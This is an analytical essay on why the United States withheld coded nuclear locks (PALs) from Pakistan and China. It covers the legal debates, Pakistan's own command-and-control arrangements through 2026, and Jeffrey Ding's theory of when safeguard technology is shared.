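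In the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007), Clint Hendler found the delay increasingly odd because rival journalists had already published the main points. NBC reported on the program in February 2004, and in February 2006 Steve Coll described the equipment on offer and the administration's arguments about PALs in the New Yorker. Kidwai had given his presentation in Washington more than a year before the Times cited it as a reason to publish.

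The administration's request was more reasonable than the length of the delay. Musharraf faced strong and sometimes violent anti-American opposition, and a front-page story in 2004 might have forced him to stop cooperating. But by 2006, Pakistani officials could already have read about the program in an American magazine. Hendler mainly complained that the delay kept readers from learning about a legal dispute while the government could still change its policy.

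Pakistan reacted much as the administration had feared, but did not end the cooperation. The Foreign Office said on 19 November that the article gave an exaggerated and "distorted picture" of Pakistan's efforts to learn from other countries, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). It added that Pakistan's "red lines" had always been clear.

### Why American officials refused the locks

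The secret program grew out of a debate within the administration after September 2001 over a more ambitious step, sharing PALs themselves. Many nuclear experts in the government were in favour because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable in the world to terrorist groups. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that a transfer would be illegal. The administration decided against it for that reason, but it also had other reasons for caution.

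Some officials feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The Clinton administration had refused to share such locks with China in the early 1990s partly for the same reason. A.Q. Khan strengthened this fear, because his customers might have bought the design of an American lock as readily as they bought centrifuges. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. His network may also have made Pakistan more receptive to help. Sanger and Broad report that it convinced the Pakistanis they needed better protection.

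In Pakistan's case, the endorsement objection concerned Iran. After 2001 few people in Washington expected Pakistan to disarm, so the United States had less to lose there by accepting its weapons. But the United States was also pressing Iran to limit its nuclear program, and its case rested on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Coll told the Columbia Journalism Review that some officials worried about losing leverage over Iran if the United States seemed careless about the treaty in Pakistan. Iran could then have complained that Washington helped nuclear states it liked and punished those it did not.

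Lee Feinstein, a former State Department official, objected that locks might lead Pakistani commanders to keep more weapons ready to use by making them more confident in their control. Outsiders believed that Pakistan kept its warheads unassembled or apart from their missiles and aircraft in peacetime. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has compared American decisions on sharing this technology, cites Lewis's post *No PALs For Paks* for the same objection, but the post recommends two articles in favour of sharing, by Gregory Giles and Dan Caldwell.

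Events in South Asia gave this objection some weight but also showed its limits. In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, India blamed Pakistan, and the two countries massed their armies along the border for months. A Pakistani general deciding whether to assemble warheads that winter would have been thinking mainly about the threat of an Indian invasion. A lock would probably have had little effect on his decision, and it would have been useful if he had assembled them. Over years of peace, though, a lock could have removed one argument against keeping weapons assembled.

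A donor could have asked Pakistan for something in return for the locks. Durrani proposed that India and Pakistan sign a protocol to keep their nuclear weapons separate from delivery systems, even during a crisis, and to tell each other if they put their weapons on full alert. He did not link this to American help. Such a promise would have answered Feinstein's objection better than withholding the locks, but India would have had to agree, and each side would have had trouble checking the other's depots.

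### Why Pakistan distrusted an American lock

Pakistani officials suspected that any American device in their warheads could contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable the weapons. The US Department of Energy guards its own weapons against the same kind of interference. The danger was worse for Pakistan because a rival could disarm it by neutralizing only a small number of warheads.

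Pakistani engineers could have inspected the lock, but they might not have found every hidden flaw. A switch operated by radio would need some kind of aerial, which a careful engineer might find. A flaw hidden in a chip, such as one that jammed the lock after a certain date, would be much harder to detect. Nobody has produced evidence that the United States planned such a device. But the possibility alone was reason enough for Pakistan's generals to distrust the lock, because their whole arsenal would have depended on the supplier's honesty.

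They also had recent experience of depending on American equipment. In 1990 the United States cut off most aid over Pakistan's nuclear program and withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already paid for. Locks need spare parts, test gear and specialists for years, and another quarrel could have interrupted their supply.

The fear of spying was better founded than the fear of a kill switch. After two attempts to assassinate Musharraf in December 2003, Sanger and Shanker reported in the New York Times that the Pentagon, under both Clinton and Bush, had studied whether American forces could seize or secure Pakistan's arsenal if the weapons seemed likely to fall into the hands of terrorists or their sympathizers. In November 2001 Seymour Hersh had reported in the New Yorker that an American special unit was exploring plans to take Pakistani warheads if Musharraf lost power. His sources were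 anonymous, but the report gave Pakistani officers reason to suspect a plan to seize the warheads when Americans asked about their depots.

An American team that fitted locks would have learned how many warheads Pakistan had, how they worked and perhaps where they were kept, all of which would help anyone planning to seize them. Sanger and Broad report that the Pakistani military was already suspicious of American fences for this reason. It therefore had far more cause to refuse locks.

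Musharraf described the pressure in his memoir, writing that the Americans doubted both his hold on power and Pakistan's ability to guard its weapons. In a 2005 interview, he said of the American equipment and training, "Frankly, I really don't know the details." He added that Pakistan allowed no "foreign intrusion" in its facilities and that its arrangements were already the best in the world. As head of both the army and the state, he probably knew more than he admitted, and his vagueness was more likely meant to protect him at home.

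The appearance of American control would have been dangerous for Musharraf even if the locks gave the United States no hidden control over Pakistan's weapons. In December 2003, a bomb under a bridge in Rawalpindi exploded seconds after his convoy had crossed, and suicide bombers tried again to kill him on 25 December. He said the following May that some junior members of the army and air force had been involved. News that Pakistan's warheads contained American locks could have angered the kind of insiders the locks were meant to stop.

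Durrani's report gives a fair idea of the help a friendly Pakistani general would accept. He wanted the Departments of Energy and Defense to teach Pakistan their technologies and procedures for protecting nuclear assets, without revealing Pakistan's military secrets to a foreign power. He proposed that the United States help with written security procedures and provide money and technical support for a new guard force. He did not ask for American locks or suggest replacing Pakistan's own system of divided arming codes with a PAL, though he described that system as less sophisticated.

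Durrani had found that the retired Pakistani officers he interviewed, especially those who had worked on the nuclear program, were comfortable with its security. Retired civil servants, scholars and journalists were much more worried and so more inclined to seek outside help, but they had the least say over whether to accept it. One asked how a country that could not manage the chaotic traffic on its roads could be sure of its nuclear weapons.

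### Harold Agnew's case for helping everyone

Harold Agnew rejected nearly all the American objections. Around 1960, he had helped promote the first PALs after seeing how lightly American weapons were guarded at NATO bases in Europe. He later directed the Los Alamos laboratory in the 1970s. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told Sanger and Broad, and he said this could apply to India, Pakistan, China and Iran. He thought the most important thing was that the people with their hands on a weapon could not use it without authorization.

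The lock is meant to prevent an unauthorized explosion, which is equally destructive whether or not Washington approves of the government that lost control of the weapon. In Agnew's view, a hostile or unstable state therefore needs a lock at least as much as a friendly one. "Lawyers say it's classified," he said, and he called that objection "nonsense". The government can declassify such information, so keeping it secret was partly a choice.

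His answer to the endorsement objection was weaker. Iran had no nuclear weapon in 2007, and the United States was trying to prevent it from getting one. A standing promise to help any country that "joins the club" would have given Iranian leaders reason to expect at least one kind of American assistance if they built a bomb. It would also have made it harder for the United States to treat that bomb as illegitimate.

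Agnew's remarks also address only American reluctance. He blamed lawyers, but the Pakistanis had their own reasons to refuse. Even a president who agreed with Agnew would have had to persuade Musharraf's generals to put American hardware in their warheads. Declassifying information would have helped, because Pakistani engineers could then have built the locks themselves. Durrani, at least, would have allowed such information to be shared, since he wanted Pakistan to outlaw exports of its weapons technology but exempt information that made weapons more secure.

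### Whether the law forbade a transfer

The officials who opposed sharing relied on American law and Article I of the NPT, which bars the United States from helping Pakistan "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons but does not mention locks.

The argument that a transfer would breach Article I is strongest for new weapons. Pakistan was still building warheads, and a PAL fitted during assembly is part of the finished weapon. An American engineer who advised on fitting it would be helping with manufacture in the ordinary sense. The argument is weaker for existing warheads, because Pakistan had already manufactured and acquired them, and a lock would make them harder to fire. But the United States could not have confined its help to existing weapons, because Pakistan would not have let Americans see which warheads received the locks.

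George Bunn, who had helped draft the NPT as the top lawyer at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Columbia Journalism Review that it was unclear whether the treaty allowed help with PALs. He was more confident that other rules prohibited it, and thought that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls, would never approve.

Hendler identified a practical line between equipment with some use outside nuclear weapons, such as a fence or a radiation detector, which is often permissible, and equipment that works only in a weapon, which is not. Article I does not make this distinction, but the distinction fits what the United States did and is easier to defend than one official opinion from the time. Sanger and Broad report that a legal analysis after September 2001 found that even protective gear for Pakistan's weapons program would violate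 both international and American law. The administration then supplied such gear for six years, so either the newspaper's summary overstated the finding or officials later took a narrower view of what the law prohibited.

The article is generally less reliable in explaining the law than in describing what officials decided on Pakistan. For example, it presents the NPT as a possible obstacle to the help given to France in the 1970s, but Article I never barred that help.

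The Atomic Energy Act was the firmer barrier, because it allowed a transfer of locks only if Pakistan contributed substantially to mutual defense and a formal agreement was put before Congress. President Bush named Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally" in June 2004, a status that makes it easier to buy American arms but does not replace the agreement the Act requires. Bush might have argued that Pakistan's help in Afghanistan was a substantial contribution, but he would then have had to defend the transfer before Congress, and both governments were trying to avoid publicity.

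The 1994 amendment, which requires no alliance, was a better legal basis for sharing information, since a coded lock can fairly be described as a means of controlling atomic weapons. The president would still have needed a formal agreement, and the amendment does not allow the transfer of devices. The Congressional Research Service, in reports on nuclear cooperation with India and Pakistan, also treated treaty commitments and American law as limits on what Washington could offer.

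Ding contrasts the State Department's lawyers, who thought the law stood in the way of sharing, with another senior official who saw no legal obstacle. The date of the official's statement is uncertain. Ding's text attributes it to a 2001 report, but his reference cites the article by Sanger and Shanker, which cannot have appeared that year because it discusses the attempts on Musharraf's life in December 2003. The official may have spoken in the autumn of 2001, when American and Pakistani officials talked to the press about nuclear security, but the reference does not establish this.

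The meaning of the remark depends on when it was made. A senior official who saw no obstacle in 2001 was disagreeing with the lawyers while the decision was still open. An official who said the same more than two years later may have been describing a program already under way, and could have meant fences or general advice. Because the remark is anonymous and its date is uncertain, it is weak evidence that transferring PALs would have been legal. The lawyers had a strong case on hardware, because the United States had no agreement with Pakistan that would have permitted such a transfer under the Act. Their reading of the NPT was more open to dispute.

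### Whether Washington shared the idea

Lewis took the Times article as definitive evidence that the United States had not shared PAL technology with Pakistan. NBC, however, had reported in a February 2004 broadcast that American money was helping Pakistan develop "secret authorization codes". On 6 November 2007 its producer Robert Windrem wrote that in 2003 the United States had secretly provided "technology and training" so that Pakistani scientists could develop PALs.

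The two accounts may be compatible. Windrem told the Columbia Journalism Review that several American and Pakistani sources had described "table top" discussions of how PALs work and why. He said a former high-ranking CIA official had confirmed the help two days before the Times article appeared. Sanger and Broad did not rule out such talks. They wrote that the United States had previously shared ideas, though not technologies, about the safeguards in its weapons, but did not say whether Pakistan had received any.

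| Form of help | Main legal difficulty | What Pakistan received by 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, sensors, detectors, helicopters | Export rules | Equipment worth tens of millions of dollars |
| Training in guarding and tracking material | Few, if it contained no protected data | Courses in the United States and an unfinished centre in Pakistan |
| The general idea of a coded lock | None, if the information was public | Discussions in 2003, according to NBC |
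| Detailed lock designs | Atomic Energy Act, perhaps Article I | Nothing that any named official has confirmed |
| The locks themselves | Atomic Energy Act and probably Article I | None |

Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who had worked in the office that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces, says that Washington wanted information about the design of Pakistan's weapons, while Pakistan wanted only the concept of the lock. Each side had a technical reason. American engineers needed to know the arming circuit, while Pakistani engineers who meant to build their own lock needed only the principle and perhaps some answers about what tended to go wrong. Khan was part of the system he describes and had reason to present Pakistan as the cautious party, but his account agrees with Durrani's insistence that Pakistan learn without disclosing information about its weapons.

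Table-top discussions would have given Pakistan roughly what Khan says it wanted, without the risk of a kill switch. Windrem thought the difference between ideas and technology hardly mattered for security, because any country able to build a nuclear weapon could easily make PALs. The trouble the United States had with its own early locks suggests this is too optimistic. Answers from someone who had worked through those problems could have saved Pakistani engineers years of work. But such answers would have been harder to defend legally than a public speech about locks, and Bunn doubted that American law or the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules permitted even table-top discussions.

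## Pakistan's own controls and the state of its arsenal since 2000

Pakistan began building its own system for controlling nuclear weapons before the United States had decided what to offer it. Pakistani officials say the system now includes coded locks of their own design. Outsiders can confirm few of the details, but Pakistan is still the best available test of the objection that locks might lead an army to keep more weapons ready for use, because American critics raised it about Pakistan's army.

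### The National Command Authority and its staff

In February 2000, four months after Musharraf's coup, Pakistan's military government announced the National Command Authority (NCA), the committee that decides nuclear policy and would order any use of the weapons. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2016), a report for the US Congress, lists its members as the prime minister, four other ministers, the heads of the armed forces and the director of the committee's staff. A nuclear strike requires consensus among them, and the chair votes last.

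Musharraf chaired the committee until 2008. In November 2009 his successor, Asif Ali Zardari, transferred the chairmanship to the prime minister. Naeem Salik, a retired brigadier, thought this might be only symbolic because the committee's staff did not change.

That staff is the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), led by an army general. It plans operations, runs storage and guards the weapons. Khalid Kidwai, its former head, said in 2015 that the NCA and the SPD kept operational control and had left the army, navy and air force only "day-to-day administrative control, some kind of technical control". An SPD official said the same year that its security and intelligence divisions employed more than 25,000 people.

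Feroz Khan, who had worked in the SPD, admits in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* that security and command were not the main concern while Pakistan was building its weapons in the 1980s and 1990s. He dates the change to the September 2001 attacks. Outsiders can check that the NCA and the SPD exist, and Pakistani law describes their duties. But nobody outside Pakistan knows how the committee would reach consensus during a war, or whether its civilian members could overrule the generals.

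### Screening, storage and codes

Pakistan tightened its screening of nuclear staff after the A.Q. Khan affair. A 2010 law lets the SPD investigate suspicious conduct and sets prison terms of up to 25 years for current or retired staff who leak secrets. An American diplomat told Congress in 2015 that Pakistan had taken the insider threat into account. The law is public, but foreigners cannot see how many people the SPD rejects or whether it misses any who pose a threat.

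Separate storage has slightly better support, because an American source also describes it. The US Department of Defense wrote in 2001 that Pakistan "probably" kept its weapons in component form and could probably assemble them fairly quickly. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that Samar Mubarakmand, a scientist who had helped lead the weapons program, said in 2013 that Pakistan kept each weapon in three or four parts, each in a different place, and assembled it "only at the eleventh hour".

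"Separate storage" can mean keeping complete warheads away from missiles, which prevents a quick launch, though a fire could still set off a warhead. It can also mean storing the nuclear core away from the explosive as well, so that an accident cannot cause a nuclear explosion. Mubarakmand seems to have meant the second. Kerr and Nikitin point out that a separate core may be easier to steal than a whole weapon, and that more storage sites mean more places to guard.

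The evidence is weakest for the coded controls. Current and former officials say that two or perhaps three people must authenticate a launch code. This may mean only that the crew checks whether an order is genuine. If so, a disobedient crew could still fire, whereas a PAL would physically stop them. Former officers say Pakistan has developed PALs without American help, and Kidwai has argued that a country able to build nuclear weapons and cruise missiles can easily build a PAL. His argument makes the claim plausible but does not show that the locks work or how many weapons have them. In 2004 Durrani described only divided arming codes, so Pakistan may have added its locks later.

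American officials who praised these arrangements had seen little of them. Hoodbhoy and Mian (2016) quote President Barack Obama saying in April 2009 that he was confident the arsenal would stay out of militants' hands, but question such public assurances. A month later Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that "we're limited in what we actually know". Musharraf said in 2009 that Pakistan had given State Department experts some insight into its command system and its procedures at nuclear sites. In November the chairman of Pakistan's joint chiefs denied that Pakistan would share any sensitive information with foreigners.

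Militants have repeatedly attacked Pakistani bases, including the Kamra air base in August 2012. Salik and Luongo noted in *Challenges for Pakistan's Nuclear Security* that none of the bases attacked by then had held nuclear weapons or components. The attacks therefore did not test the SPD's guards.

### Nasr and the delegation of launch authority

In April 2011 Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a truck-mounted missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, later extended to 70. Its range is too short to reach strategic targets in India, so its only evident nuclear use is against invading troops. Kidwai said Pakistan developed it because some Indians thought they could fight a limited conventional war without provoking a nuclear response. He described an Indian plan, known as "cold start", to attack with eight or nine brigades within two to four days.

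This schedule makes separate storage harder to maintain. To use the Nasr in time, Pakistan would have to bring the parts together, mount the warheads and move the launchers toward the border within a few days, possibly under air attack. The Pakistani military calls the missile a "quick response system", which suggests that it wants to shorten these steps.

US intelligence has listed the Nasr as deployed since 2013, the year Mubarakmand said that Pakistan never kept assembled weapons in peacetime. Both statements can be true if the launchers are at their garrisons and the warheads are elsewhere. At Gujranwala, about 60 kilometres from the border, satellite images show trucks that resemble Nasr launchers and a possible loading hall, connected by a covered passage to what looks like a weapons bunker. The bunker would make quick loading possible, but all of Pakistan's nuclear-capable launchers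 can probably carry conventional warheads too, and the images don't show what is inside.

American officials worried most about the security of Pakistan's battlefield nuclear weapons after deployment. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said in 2016 that such weapons "cannot be made as secure" once deployed. Michael Krepon, an American specialist on South Asia, had argued in 2008 that weapons on the move are more exposed to accidents and insiders than weapons in guarded depots. He added that Pakistan might move them anyway because India can find the depots on satellite images and attack them.

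Critics expect the army to let commanders in the field decide when to fire, at least once a war has begun. A unit facing Indian tanks may lose contact with headquarters, or may fire because it expects to lose its launchers. Kidwai has said that the NCA keeps operational control, but Pakistan could change that arrangement in a few hours. Pakistan also has reasons to leave the question partly open. It wants Washington to believe that the weapons are under tight control, but it gains some deterrence if India suspects that a local commander could use them.

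The effect of a lock depends on when the NCA releases the codes to Nasr units, so a lock would not settle the dispute over delegation. Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, describes Pakistani doctrine as requiring a "sudden transition" from peace to war, which leaves little time to decide when to release them.

### Weapons at sea

A submarine on patrol cannot collect weapon parts stored on land. It could carry the parts separately and have the crew assemble them at sea, but the same crew would then control all of them. To retaliate at once, it has to carry complete warheads, and the government must rely on locks, procedures or the crew's obedience.

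Pakistan has moved slowly toward arming submarines with nuclear weapons. It created a naval strategic command in 2012 and tested the Babur-3, a submarine-launched cruise missile with a declared range of 450 kilometres, in 2017 and 2018. Kristensen and colleagues found no announced test since then. They expect Pakistan to put the missile on its three older French-designed submarines, and think the eight Hangor-class submarines it has ordered from China could eventually carry it too. China had launched two of the eight by March 2025. No public source describes how the navy would store the warheads, or shows that a Pakistani submarine has carried one.

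### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and in early May fired conventional missiles at targets there. The two countries exchanged strikes for four days. Pakistan later paid for repairs at several places, including several air bases whose aircraft may have a nuclear role.

Two Pakistani actions looked like nuclear signals. On 3 May, before the Indian strikes began, Pakistan test-fired the Abdali, a short-range missile that it has described as nuclear-capable. On 10 May the prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the NCA. The defence minister then told Pakistani television that nuclear use was a "very distant possibility" and claimed the meeting had never happened. In the February 2019 crisis, by contrast, a senior Pakistani official had pointed to an NCA meeting as a warning to India.

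A third episode, at the Kirana Hills, is less clear. Videos by local people suggest at least one explosion at this former nuclear test site, which has tunnels that Pakistan may use for handling weapons and missiles. India denied targeting the site. Kristensen and colleagues think the explosion may have been unintentional, and found no sign of damage. The rumours about it illustrate Korda's warning, quoted by Dawn (2025), that disinformation adds to the risk of a "catastrophic miscalculation".

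Christopher Clary, an American political scientist, concluded that open nuclear signaling was lower than in many earlier crises between the two countries. In *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), Sadia Tasleem argues that Pakistan chose to play down its nuclear weapons after the fighting because the army gains more politically from conventional success. No public evidence shows whether Pakistan moved or assembled any warheads during those four days.

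### The new nuclear commander

In November 2025 Pakistan's parliament passed the 27th constitutional amendment. It abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs and made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well, which placed him above the navy and air force chiefs. The reform also created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command to oversee the nuclear forces of all three services. The prime minister appoints this commander from among serving army generals, on Munir's recommendation, and nobody can challenge the appointment in court, according to The Express Tribune.

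The first commander, General Aamer Raza, took the post on 24 July 2026. Zee News' *After Asim Munir, who is Gen Syed Aamer Raza?* reports that he had served in neither the SPD nor the army's nuclear missile command. On 20 August the National Assembly amended the 2010 law on the NCA to account for the new posts. The Quint's *General Aamer Raza’s Appointment Signals a New Military Order in Pakistan* (2026) had reported that the amendments would probably make Munir the NCA's deputy chairman, but the published accounts of the vote do not confirm this.

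The prime minister still chairs the NCA, which keeps the final decision on using the weapons. Accounts of the chain of command below it differ. Chatham House, in *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025), expected Munir to have full command of the SPD, while Banerji, in *Pakistan Names New Nuclear Command Chief* (2026), expects its director to report to Raza. Banerji is a former Indian intelligence official, so he is not a neutral observer. Both can be right if Raza answers to Munir.

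Supporters of the reform say it creates one clear line of command, which may help stop a rebellious junior officer. It does less to prevent misuse by those at the top, because the army chief now has a say in choosing the person who runs the nuclear forces. The reform also gives the army more power, which may make the weapons quicker to use if Arceneaux is right about politically strong armies.

### The arsenal and contact with Washington

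Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Pakistan has about 170 warheads and could have around 200 by the late 2020s. They have less confidence in this estimate than in those for most other nuclear states. They think the stockpile typically grows by 5 to 10 warheads a year, yet their total has not changed since 2023, so the round figure is quite uncertain. According to the EurAsian Times (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also gives 170 and counted no new Pakistani warheads in 2025. The two estimates are not independent, because Kristensen's colleague Korda works on both.

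The public estimate of Pakistan's arsenal in 2016 was 110 to 130 nuclear weapons. If the risk per weapon and Pakistan's practices stayed the same, an increase from 120 to 170 weapons would raise the total risk by about 40 percent.

The public record contains very little about American contact with Pakistan on weapon security after 2016, when Kerr and Nikitin described past training and the sharing of good practice. Pakistan had said in 2009 that it would choose only "non-intrusive" measures. Public dealings after 2016 were mostly about other matters, such as the December 2024 sanctions on the state complex that builds Pakistan's missiles. No public source from 2025 or 2026 describes a working program to protect Pakistani weapons. One could still exist, since the earlier program stayed officially secret for years.

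### Whether withholding locks kept the weapons apart

How Pakistan's experience bears on the readiness objection depends on two facts that outsiders cannot check.

| | Weapons in parts in peacetime | Weapons assembled in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Working Pakistani locks | Evidence against the objection | Fits the objection, but fear of India could also explain it |
| No working locks | Fits the objection, but other reasons could explain it | Withholding American locks failed to keep readiness low |

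Pakistani officials say that the weapons have locks and are stored in parts. If both claims are true, locks did not lead Pakistan to keep its weapons constantly ready, even though its generals had more reason to trust their own devices than American ones. But both claims come largely from the same officials, who want the world to think that the arsenal is safe. The American statement on separate storage dates from 2001, before the Nasr missile and most of the claims about locks.

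The Nasr is better evidence that a state can seek faster weapons without American locks. Pakistan built it while the United States was withholding them, and Kidwai explained it by pointing to Indian brigades. This supports the view that the threat from India matters more than locks in deciding how ready the weapons are. Locks may still have had some effect. Pakistani officials were describing shared launch codes by 2002, nine years before the Nasr's first test, and confidence in such controls may have made a battlefield weapon easier to accept.

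Separate storage also began before Washington refused the locks, so the refusal cannot have caused it, though it may have helped to preserve it. That effect is hard to test, because Pakistan's generals would probably have rejected American locks, and American experts may have explained the idea behind them to Pakistani scientists in 2003. Records showing when each weapon received a lock and when crews assembled it might help, but they are secret if they exist at all.

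## Why the United States shared with some states and not with others

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that whether the United States shares this technology depends partly on the technology itself and partly on how well American scientists already know the other country's scientists. Neither friendship nor the size of the danger explains both its decision on the Soviet Union and its decision on Pakistan. In 1962 the United States told the Soviet Union, its main enemy, about coded locks. After September 2001 it refused to give the locks to Pakistan, a wartime partner whose arsenal many American experts considered dangerously vulnerable.

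### Ding's theory

Ding (2024) argues in *Keep your enemies safer* that a state with good safeguards should want its rivals to have them too, because an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion anywhere endangers other countries. Yet the United States has shared some safeguards and withheld others. Earlier explanations focused on the risks to the state sharing the technology, mainly political embarrassment and the spread of nuclear weapons. Ding adds that sharing also depends on how complex the safeguard is. Scientists can explain a simple one, such as the idea of a lock, in a speech to strangers, but they can transfer a device built into a weapon only if they already have working ties with the other state's scientists.

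The United States shared with some states and not with others partly because the technology depends on tacit knowledge. Engineers who have made a lock work have to explain how they did it, usually over many meetings, and the people they are helping have to be willing to describe their own difficulties.

The other reason is that each side fears revealing secrets about its own weapons. Scientists who have worked together learn which subjects they can discuss safely and whether the other side will respect a refusal to discuss others. American and Soviet specialists gained some of this experience in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear tests.

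The table arranges Ding's four cases by the complexity of the measure and the strength of the ties.

| | Weak ties between scientists | Strong ties between scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Simple measures | Soviet Union, early 1960s: shared | No case |
| Complex measures | China, 1990s: withheld; Pakistan, from 1998: withheld | Russia, from 1994: shared |

In this theory, ties between laboratories are necessary for sharing but not sufficient, so two friendly laboratories might still share nothing. The theory would be refuted if one country had given a lock to another and their engineers had never worked together.

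Ding supports the theory with 20 interviews and archival documents. Interviews are hard to avoid because so many of the records are still secret, but people who spent years on laboratory exchanges may overrate what the exchanges achieved. China is the most important case in his design because its scientists, unlike Pakistan's, had visited the American weapons laboratories and asked for locks themselves.

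### China's requests for locks

Ding's Chinese case covers the 1990s, but Chinese interest in American PALs began at least a decade earlier. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces the contacts to Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who had close but little-known connections to China's weapons program. Yang visited Los Alamos in 1978. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, the laboratory's former director, to become the first Westerner to visit the Lop Nur test site. Agnew's hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. He later recalled that Department of Energy officials said the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow such help.

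The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a poor reason to refuse China. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, before the treaty's January 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states, so Article I barred the United States from giving China weapons but not from helping it put locks on its own. The legal obstacle was the Atomic Energy Act, because China was not an ally. Officials turned the request down before any engineer had to work out whether sharing a lock would reveal too much.

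Contacts between the laboratories grew anyway. In June 1988 Yang brought five Chinese weapons scientists to Los Alamos. In June 1990, a year after the Tiananmen killings, five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that only two were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three had links to American intelligence analysis.

One of those three was Danny Stillman, who went to China nine times in the 1990s and wrote a 506-page manuscript on its weapons program. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that a court let the Central Intelligence Agency block 23 sections of the manuscript as classified. Yanliang Pan writes in the *Foreign Service Journal* that what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of China's test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons. Ding counts Chinese suspicion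 among the obstacles to sharing, and these visits gave China some reason for it.

Chinese specialists brought up PALs again during laboratory visits in the 1990s. According to Ding, the US government could not decide how to respond, but the 2007 New York Times article on Pakistan reported that it refused. In either account, no American PAL is known to have reached China.

Ding reports that the American and Chinese sides were also confused about each other's terms. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so an American who proposed to talk about weapon security might have meant a fence while his Chinese colleague thought of a coded lock or protection against fire.

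### How Washington narrowed the program

The best opportunity came in 1994. In February, a Chinese delegation that included Hu Side, who would soon head the country's weapons academy, and General Qian Shaojun visited all three American weapons laboratories. The visitors also asked to see the Nevada test site in return for the American visit to Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused, although Soviet specialists had worked at the site in 1988.

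Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, went to China in March and sent his department a white paper at the end of May. He and his colleagues concluded that China had built its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked both one-point safety and insensitive high explosive. If so, a fire or a dropped warhead was more dangerous in China than in the United States, and American advice on warhead safety could have been valuable.

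Advice on insensitive high explosive would also have been advice on warhead design. China was preparing to stop nuclear testing, and its scientists told Hecker in October 1994 that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. In July 1996 China claimed to have tested a device with insensitive high explosive. According to a history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, the same series of tests helped China develop smaller and lighter warheads. Advice on the explosive could therefore have helped China build a safer and more capable arsenal sooner.

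The State Department approved contacts between the laboratories in July 1994 but soon limited them to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material. Hecker had recommended including nuclear weapon safety, which particularly interested his hosts. Officials from six agencies oversaw the program, and Hecker writes that most of them worried about espionage and about China's links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. Los Alamos lost touch with many of the weapons scientists it had met, because other institutes handled most of the approved subjects.

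The work that went ahead was useful but had little to do with warheads. Its main achievement was a week-long demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998, which covered equipment and methods for guarding and counting nuclear material. Los Alamos hoped that wider scientific work would build enough trust to work on weapon safety later.

### The Cox report and its aftermath

The postponed sharing with China never took place. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican from California, to investigate Chinese acquisition of American missile and space technology. The committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories after learning that a Chinese informant had given American intelligence evidence in 1995 that China knew details of American warheads. It published its findings on 25 May 1999. According to the Congressional Research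 Service's *China*, the central charge was that China had stolen classified information on the W88, an advanced submarine warhead, and six other American warheads.

The report's chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design* (1999) also cast suspicion on the exchanges. It lists "extensive interactions" with scientists from the American weapons laboratories among China's methods of collecting intelligence, alongside espionage and reading published work. On this view, secrets could leak through the working ties that Ding thinks make sharing possible.

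Other investigators accepted part of the charge. That April, an intelligence assessment had confirmed that China obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its program. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage and thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel wanted a separate study of the laboratory contacts and noted that the contacts might be valuable for safety and command and control. A group of scholars at Stanford found some of the Cox committee's facts wrong and some of its conclusions unwarranted.

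The Chinese government broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. Hu told Hecker that the report had hurt China's weapons scientists personally, because many Chinese believed its claim that the scientists owed their success to theft. When the two sides explored resuming contact in 2003 and 2004, General Qian wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official in charge of the laboratories, favoured resuming. He could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and the weapons laboratories never resumed their joint program.

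Hecker is defending a program he championed, so his view that it was the right course calls for some caution. His account of how it shrank seems more reliable, because it matches his complaints at the time and shows his own side, the laboratories, losing nearly every argument in Washington.

### Unofficial talks up to 2026

Civilian cooperation with China on guarding nuclear material resumed in the 2000s. From 2014 Stanford University also ran unofficial workshops with Chinese experts, some of them from the weapons academy's arms control staff. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) reports that the workshops dealt with radiological terrorism, North Korea and civilian nuclear power. To avoid transferring technology by accident, the organizers concentrated on defining threats and analysing possible responses. The pandemic stopped the workshops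 in early 2020.

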